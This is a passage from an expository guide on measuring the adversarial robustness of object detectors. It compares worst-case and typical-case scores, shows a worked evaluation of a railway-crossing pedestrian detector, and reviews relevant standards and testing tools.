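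Robey and colleagues also describe a measure that Rice and colleagues proposed in 2021. It raises the loss to a power q, averages over perturbations and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to how robust the model becomes. For example, if the loss is 100 minus the score, detector A comes out ahead at q = 9 and detector B at q = 10, but an operator can't tell how many failures either value of q allows.

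### Scores that bunch at the top

Some researchers also object that worst-case scores near zero can't be used to rank models, as happened with the segmentation models in SemSegBench, the companion benchmark to DetecBench. A tester can often fix this by reducing the perturbation budget until the scores spread out, and the test is still a worst-case test.

Typical-case scores can also bunch together near 100 per cent. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ways of training image classifiers, using 229 models. It measured accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a correctly classified image stays correct under random noise. The table shows results, in per cent, for four versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Noise levels of 0.03 and 0.12 are about 8 and 31 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training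 meant to improve probabilistic robustness. The last two columns are the paper's probabilities multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Stays correct, noise 0.03 | All images, noise 0.03 | All images, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
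| With random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

The first row is the best evidence that worst-case points are rare. The ordinary network withstands 97.64 per cent of random perturbations on average, yet AutoAttack breaks it on every image. The noise results for all four networks fall within about two points of each other, so by that measure the ordinary network looks nearly as robust as the other three, although it is far weaker under attack than the two adversarially trained networks.

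Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate methods may have little practical use. But their measure excludes images that the network misclassifies even without noise, and adversarial training increases the number of those images. When all images are counted, PGD training is about 9 points less accurate than ordinary training under the weaker noise. It is more accurate only under the stronger noise, by about 35 points.

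The same choice affects a disagreement with Robey and colleagues, who reported that their method beat all others by six points when a network had to withstand 99 per cent of perturbations. Zhang and colleagues point out that Robey and colleagues' code includes misclassified images. Without those images, PGD training has a pass rate of 98.01 per cent on this test, and Robey and colleagues' method has 92.56 per cent. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 82.2 and 83.2 per cent, which puts Robey and colleagues' method slightly ahead. An operator who wants to know how often the system will be right needs to count the misclassified images, although leaving them out isolates the effect of the noise.

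*PRBench* covers only classifiers. Among detector benchmarks, PADetBench comes closest to a typical-case test because it scores each detector over a fixed mix of weather, distances and viewing angles. However, it reports mAP and average recall, not the probability of failure for individual objects.

### When harsh assumptions multiply

A cautious tester might assume that the attacker has the detector's weights, can edit every pixel and attacks at the worst moment, and that nothing else in the system corrects the error. Each assumption may be reasonable alone. But if each held independently for one attack in ten, all four would hold for one attack in 10,000, and the test would cover a situation that hardly anyone expects.

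Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers face a whole system, and that getting past it takes time and skill as well as computation. Facebook's spam detector, for instance, has four layers, and the top ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can block most attacks. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit. A threat model that counts only queries would not account for that time.

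The weak step in the arithmetic is the assumption of independence. Someone who has stolen a detector's weights will probably also choose when to attack and study the rest of the system. The effects of harsh conditions also don't always add up, since bad weather weakened several of the attacks in PADetBench.

In simulations of whole driving systems by Wang, Luo and colleagues, none of the existing stop-sign attacks made the car run the sign in the main test. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign 53.1 per cent of the time on average over all distances, but the detector still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 15 metres away, while the car still had room to stop.

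The reassuring result depended on the car's tracker and braking settings, though. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested one unmodified attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour with other settings. When the car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it ran the sign in 20 per cent of trials with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. When it braked harder, at 6.0 metres per second squared, it always stopped. Averaged over six combinations of tracker and braking settings, the original attack succeeded in about 18 per cent of trials and the redesigned version in about 98 per cent.

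Pedestrians were less well protected. At 25 miles per hour, a car using YOLOv3 never hit a person wearing the original adversarial T-shirt, but it hit the person in 50 per cent of trials at 30 and 80 per cent at 35. Each rate comes from only ten runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the results show that a tester can't assume the rest of the system will compensate for a detector's mistakes.

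The strongest support for the sceptics comes from a study of commercial traffic-sign recognition by Wang, Xie and colleagues, in which only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked. But those two succeeded every time, on one car model. The average success rate of 6.67 per cent is a fair summary if an attacker picks an attack and a car at random. It understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable model, because an attacker targeting them would choose one of the two combinations that work.

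### How common would attackers have to be?

The choice between detectors A and B can be made to depend on a single number. Let q be the share of cases in which an attacker finds the detector's worst condition, with ordinary conditions in the rest. The expected scores are

A: 49.55(1 − q) + 5q

B: 39.9(1 − q) + 30q

They are equal when q = 9.65/34.65, or about 28 per cent. A is the better choice below that share and B is better above it.

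Attackers don't always succeed. If an attack finds the worst condition in only half of attempts and does no harm in the rest, attackers have to be present in about 56 per cent of cases before B is better. With a success rate of 6.67 per cent, A would remain better even if attackers were present in every case.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind for three real classifiers, one with no defence and two that had been through different forms of adversarial training, called ALP and M-PGD. ALP was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. A stronger attack than the 10-step one used in the comparison might have reduced ALP's advantage and raised that figure.

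M-PGD was not the best choice at any share, although it was more accurate than ALP on clean images and more robust than the undefended model. To see how this can happen, suppose the example includes a third detector, C, that averages 42 in ordinary conditions and scores 10 in its worst. C beats B in ordinary conditions and A in the worst case. At q = 28 per cent, A and B both have an expected score of about 37, while C has about 33. A beats C at every share below 60 per cent, and B beats C at every share above 10 per cent, so C never comes first. A tester who picks C because it looks balanced will have the worst of the three detectors at any share between 10 and 60 per cent.

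Estimating q is difficult because its value depends on which cases count. Hardly any of the cars that pass a roadside camera will carry an adversarial wrap, so q is close to zero for counting traffic. If the police use the same camera to find people who are trying to avoid it, q could be high among the few cars they are looking for. Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

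### Who chooses the distribution?

A failure probability depends on a distribution that somebody has to choose, although it can look more objective than a worst case. In *PRBench*, the ordinary network kept 47.07 per cent of its correct answers under uniform noise of size 0.12, but 30.6 per cent under Gaussian noise of the same size. *PADetBench* gives ten kinds of weather equal weight, which does not match the mix of weather on any particular road.

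A tester can sometimes derive the distribution. Earlier stop-sign attacks treated every size of the sign in the image as equally likely, but Wang, Luo and colleagues worked out how often each size occurs. A sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. A car approaching at constant speed spends equal time on each metre of road, so the frequency of each size is proportional to 1/s².

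How often each sign size appears can greatly affect an attack's success rate. For example, a sign might grow from 30 to 416 pixels as the car approaches, and an attack might always hide it below 100 pixels and never above. If all sizes were equally likely, the attack would succeed in 18 per cent of frames, but with the frequencies from the formula, it succeeds in 75 per cent. We can't tell from either figure whether the car will stop, since it may not need to see the sign until it is closer.

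Attackers choose their conditions, so no such calculation is available for them. In a passage giving his own view in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors rarely matters. For security, it matters more whether an error is easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many models. An attack that takes a single gradient step picks one image from a continuous range. The probability of hitting exactly that image at random is zero, yet it fools most undefended models. This is a strong objection to using random noise to measure security, but not to using it to predict accidents.

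Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between attackers who must commit to their attacks before the defender builds the model and attackers who can study the finished detector first. In the first case, the attacks form a distribution that the defender can sample and train against, so an average over recent attacks makes sense. Spam filtering often works a little like this, because the operator can collect new spam and retrain. In the second case, recent attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. A detector in a car that rarely receives updates is closer to this second case.

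Attacks also improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports circumventing seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The original stop-sign attacks never made the simulated car run the sign, but the redesigned ones did in about 70 per cent of trials. A measured worst case can also become outdated, since a better search may lower it. But the tester can rerun that search under the same threat model, whereas updating a typical-case estimate also requires a new guess about which attacks people will use.

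## How can settings be chosen and reported so that the result can be interpreted?

A robustness score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what attacker the tester assumed and how thoroughly the tester searched for attacks. The example below follows one evaluation from the deployment to the final table of results. All its measurements are invented.

A railway company has cameras at its level crossings. Each camera sends video to a server, where a detector looks for pedestrians on the tracks and raises an alarm if it finds one. Staff in a control room watch the same video.

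### From the deployment to a threat model

The tester first identifies who could attack and what they could change. Suppose an intruder has broken into the network between the camera and the server. The intruder can edit every frame, but obvious changes would alert the staff, so the tester limits the change to each pixel value, with a main budget of 8/255. The intruder may also have copied the detector's weights from the server, so the tester assumes white-box access. The server shrinks each frame for the detector after the intruder has edited it, so the attack has to compute its gradient through the shrinking step as well as the detector.

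The intruder could also replay an old recording of an empty crossing. No detector can withstand that, so the company has to prevent it by securing the network.

The tester fits a separate perturbation to each image, using a 100-step search that takes about five seconds per frame on the tester's hardware. The camera sends 25 frames a second, so an intruder working on live video would probably prepare a single perturbation and add it to every frame. Winter and colleagues note that such universal perturbations are generally less effective than ones fitted to each image, so the tester's result should be conservative relative to this intruder.

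Next, the tester identifies the harm and decides how to measure it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) does this for a car that has to detect stop signs. It starts from the number of signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles, then considers how many frames show each sign, how many detections the car needs before it reacts, and its stopping distance on a bad road. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

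Hawkins deals with ordinary errors, but a tester can measure the same requirements under attack. However, a detector could meet the 95 per cent figure by always missing one sign in twenty and always finding the rest, if every sign appears in the same number of frames. Attackers would want that kind of failure, so a tester should also check how misses are spread over individual signs.

For the crossing, the main harm is a missed person. In each image, the tester marks one person on the tracks as the target. The target counts as detected if a box labelled "person" overlaps them with an IoU of at least 0.3 and has a confidence of at least 0.4, the threshold the alarm uses. A loose overlap is enough because the alarm depends only on whether someone is there, not on their exact position. If an attack changes the label to "dog", the person counts as missed, so the measure covers wrong labels as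 well as missing boxes. The other harm is detecting a person on empty tracks, which stops trains unnecessarily. The tester measures this on separate images of empty crossings.

### Tuning the search

The tester sets aside 200 development images from crossings that won't appear in the final test, and tries different searches on them with a budget of 8:

| Trial | Search | Targets still detected, per cent |
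|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD, 10 steps of 8, total loss | 61.0 |
| 2 | PGD, 20 steps of 2, total loss | 43.5 |
| 3 | PGD, 20 steps of 2, target's confidence | 31.0 |
| 4 | PGD, 100 steps of 2, target's confidence | 28.5 |
| 5 | APGD, 100 steps, target's confidence | 24.0 |
| 6 | as trial 5, with 5 random restarts | 21.5 |
| 7 | as trial 6, with 200 steps | 21.0 |
| 8 | as trial 6, with 10 restarts | 21.0 |
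| 9 | as trial 6, plus a loss on box overlap | 21.5 |

From trial 3 on, the attack lowers the highest confidence of any "person" box on the target, because that confidence is more closely tied to the harm than the detector's total loss is. In trial 9, the tester runs the attack once with each loss and keeps the more harmful result for each person.

After every step, the attack checks whether the target person is still detected under the alarm's own rule. It keeps the first image in which the person is missed, because a later step could cause the person to be detected again. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues similarly record the best perturbation an attack finds rather than the last one, which they describe as an improvement over many existing libraries.

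The tester freezes the settings from trial 6, because more steps, more restarts or a different loss hides at most one more person in 200 from the detector. This doesn't prove that the search is good. RobustDet's scores also levelled off as its designers added steps, so the tester varies the step size and the loss too.

The fabrication attack needs its own tuning, and attack settings need to be tuned again for every other detector in the comparison, because Mura and colleagues point out that the best settings may change from one model to another.

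### Checks that expose a weak search

Before the final test, the tester uses the development images for three checks.

The worst-case score cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. If 21.5 per cent of targets are still detected at a budget of 8 and 30 per cent at 16, the search at 16 has failed. Its steps may be the wrong size for the larger budget, or it may be lowering a loss that no longer matches the harm. The tester should fix the search, but until then 21.5 per cent is a valid upper bound on the worst-case score at both budgets.

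An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce the detector's score to nearly zero, since it could replace the whole image. If the detector still finds many targets, the gradient is probably useless to the attack, or the code contains an error, such as a limit the tester forgot to remove. An adversarial patch can already change its pixels by any amount, so the tester can instead enlarge the patch until it covers the person.

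White-box attacks should do more damage than transfer attacks with the same budget. If they don't, the white-box search has missed effective perturbations, often because a processing step blocks or distorts the gradient. The tester should report the lower of the detector's two scores and look for such a step.

The three checks detect broken searches more reliably than weak ones. For example, a search that misses the same fraction of damaging images at every budget can pass all three.

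### Reading the results

The tester now runs the frozen attacks on 1,000 new images of people and 1,000 of empty tracks, each from a different video. The fresh images remove the bias from picking the lowest of nine scores. Detector B is a rival product that the company is considering, with its own tuned attack. The first four columns of results show the percentage of targets detected, and the last shows the percentage of empty images with a false person:

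| Budget | Detector A, random noise | Detector A, transfer attack | Detector A, white-box attack | Detector B, white-box attack | Detector A, false person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 91 | 1 |
| 1 | 96 | 95 | 81 | 76 | 6 |
| 2 | 96 | 92 | 62 | 60 | 19 |
| 4 | 95 | 86 | 41 | 45 | 47 |
| 8 | 95 | 71 | 23 | 30 | 82 |
| 16 | 91 | 48 | 6 | 11 | 97 |

At the main budget of 8, detector A finds at most 23 per cent of people under the worst attack. False alarms are even easier to cause than missed people, since the attack causes them in 82 per cent of empty images.

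The top row gives typical-case results for ordinary use, which readers can interpret only if the report states where the images came from. Here the tester drew them at random from all the occasions in one year when somebody crossed, so rain, darkness and low sun appear as often as they really do. The noise column is also a typical-case measure, a form of probabilistic robustness. The noise changes each pixel value independently by a random amount up to the budget, with all amounts equally likely. Noise of size 8 hides hardly anyone, so the 23 per cent reflects deliberate attack rather than random camera noise.

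If the company can keep its weights secret, the transfer column is more relevant. But the 71 per cent comes from one substitute model, and an attacker with a better one could do more damage.

Testing at a single budget would have hidden the most useful comparison, which is how the detectors' ranking changes with the budget. Detector A is better on clean images, the two are about equal at a budget of 2, and B is better from 4 upwards. Cinà and colleagues warn that the success rate at one budget depends heavily on which budget the tester picks, and recommend a robustness curve, which plots the score against the budget. They also warn against comparing models by the area under this curve, because that area also depends on the clean score.

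A tester can get the curve by running the attack at each budget, as here, or by finding the smallest perturbation that hides each person. If the smallest budgets for five people are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, the attack hides three people at a budget of 4 and four people at a budget of 8. Mura and colleagues use the second method to compute their curves for classifiers. It should also work for a detector if the tester asks a yes-or-no question about each person, though it has no obvious equivalent for mAP.

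### How precise are the numbers?

With n separate people and a detected share p, the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

The formula gives a range of 20.4 to 25.6 per cent for the 23 per cent, and 94.8 to 97.2 per cent for the 96 per cent on clean images, so the test doesn't quite establish that the detector meets a 95 per cent requirement. The formula assumes the images are independent. With a thousand consecutive frames of the same person, the result would be much less certain than the range given by the formula. If the score counts several people per image, the tester can resample whole images at random many times and see how much the score varies.

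When two detectors face the same images, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between their detection rates. At a budget of 4, A detects 41 per cent and B 45 per cent, and their separate intervals overlap. But if B finds 110 people whom A misses, and A finds 70 whom B misses, the interval for B's lead is about 1.4 to 6.6 points, so B is probably better at this budget.

These intervals only account for the random choice of images. A weak search also introduces error, which always makes the detector look more robust than it is, so a better attack could push the score well below 20.4.

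The report should therefore list all nine trials, including the discarded ones. A reader can see from trials 1 to 3 how much the result depends on the step size and loss, and from trials 7 to 9 that further effort gained little. The list also shows which attacks nobody has tried.

Readers also need enough detail to repeat the attack, including the code version, the number of gradient steps and queries, and where in the processing the attacker acts. Cinà and colleagues found that public code libraries often include rewritten attacks that haven't been checked against the original code. Some attacks crash under certain conditions, and some can't use a different budget for each image.

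### Saving computing time

The main attack uses up to 500 gradient steps per image. At 0.05 seconds per step, 1,000 images take about seven hours for one budget and one type of failure. Computing the full table with the slower attacks in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues would take much longer.

Using fewer images is a safe way to reduce computation, since it widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the result in the detector's favour. With 250 images, the interval around 23 per cent would be about 5 points either way.

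Stopping as soon as a person disappears is also safe here. At a budget of 8, the detector already misses 40 of the 1,000 people without an attack, the attack hides another 730, and 230 are still detected after all 500 steps. If hiding someone takes 50 steps on average, the total is 730 × 50 + 230 × 500 = 151,500 steps instead of 500,000. The tester can save more steps by starting with the smallest budget and skipping anyone already hidden, because anyone hidden at 4 is also hidden at 8. But skipping people forces the curve to fall, which would conceal a failure of the first check, so the tester has to run that check without skipping anyone.

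Early stopping is riskier when the measure is a matter of degree rather than simply success or failure. Further steps might still lower mAP, and an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation may stop at one that is larger than necessary. In AttackBench, the VFGA attack was very fast because it stopped early, but its success rate fell notably on more complex models.

Using fewer steps, restarts or losses saves time but weakens the attack, so the tester should first measure how much this raises the detector's score. One way is to run a much longer attack on a random 100 of the 230 objects that the detector still finds after the shorter one. If the longer attack hides 3 of the 100, running it on all 230 would probably lower the score only from 23 to about 22.3 per cent.

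### What do official documents require?

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the US standards institute NIST's terminology in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary report known as AI 100-2. They write that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because the papers use different assumptions and methods. They ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and to evaluate its accuracy and robustness together. A defence that improves one and worsens the other is not clearly an improvement, and detectors A and B present the same trade-off. The report's section on evaluation gives no budget, step size or number of steps.

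Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but it specifies no attack settings and leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

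Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates natural robustness, which often concerns changes in the data, from adversarial robustness. A report with only a worst-case or only a typical-case score would give evidence on just one kind of robustness.

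The ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) states that providing detailed requirements is "not possible" because uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It calls for manufacturers to make an assurance argument for each project, meaning a structured case, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It also has clauses on metrics, thresholds and testing methods. ISO's description of the scope lists risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but doesn't mention attacks. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

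Attacks on vehicles fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) calls the standard's requirements for verification and validation "very high-level". A planned technical report, TR 8477, is meant to add non-binding guidance.

More specific standards exist. GuardAI's *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026) collected 886 standards and selected two for in-depth analysis, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, as directly applicable to the robustness of neural networks in safety-critical systems.

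### Public test tools

Public tools also leave most settings to the user. The Adversarial Test Toolbox from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS runs white-box and transfer attacks and supports detection datasets such as COCO. Users define the models, data and attack algorithms themselves, according to ITEA 4's *Adversarial Test Toolbox* page.

IBM Research developed HEART, an open-source library that is part of a US Department of Defense programme for testing AI. Its guides for detectors cover patch attacks and a defence based on JPEG compression, but its AutoAttack guide covers only classifiers.

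HEART's *DoD Tutorial* ("DoD" stands for drone object detection) tests a defence without the white-box check. It strongly compresses attacked images before passing them to a DETR detector, which raises mAP from 0.085 to 0.274, and concludes that the defence can be effective. But the attack uses the gradients of the undefended detector, so it is only a transfer attack on the defended system. The attack also takes a single step of 0.01, a third of its stated budget of 0.03.

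According to the tutorial, the attack would ideally target the full system, but gradients can't pass back through the compression. Vassilev and colleagues describe Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique for such cases. The attack runs the real compression when it computes the detector's output, but uses a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. For JPEG, the simplest approximation is to assume that compression leaves the image unchanged.

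The tutorial then tries a patch and calls it an adaptive attack because compression is less likely to remove a strong local pattern. This choice of attack takes the defence into account, but the patch is still optimised on the undefended detector. Li and colleagues call their attacks adaptive because the attacks use the full gradient of the detector under test. By that standard, the tutorial never runs an adaptive attack on the compressed system.

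HEART is also a curated subset of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library whose version of APGD performed badly in AttackBench. That result concerns classifiers, so it doesn't show that HEART's detector attacks are weak. A user could find out whether they are by running the three checks on them.
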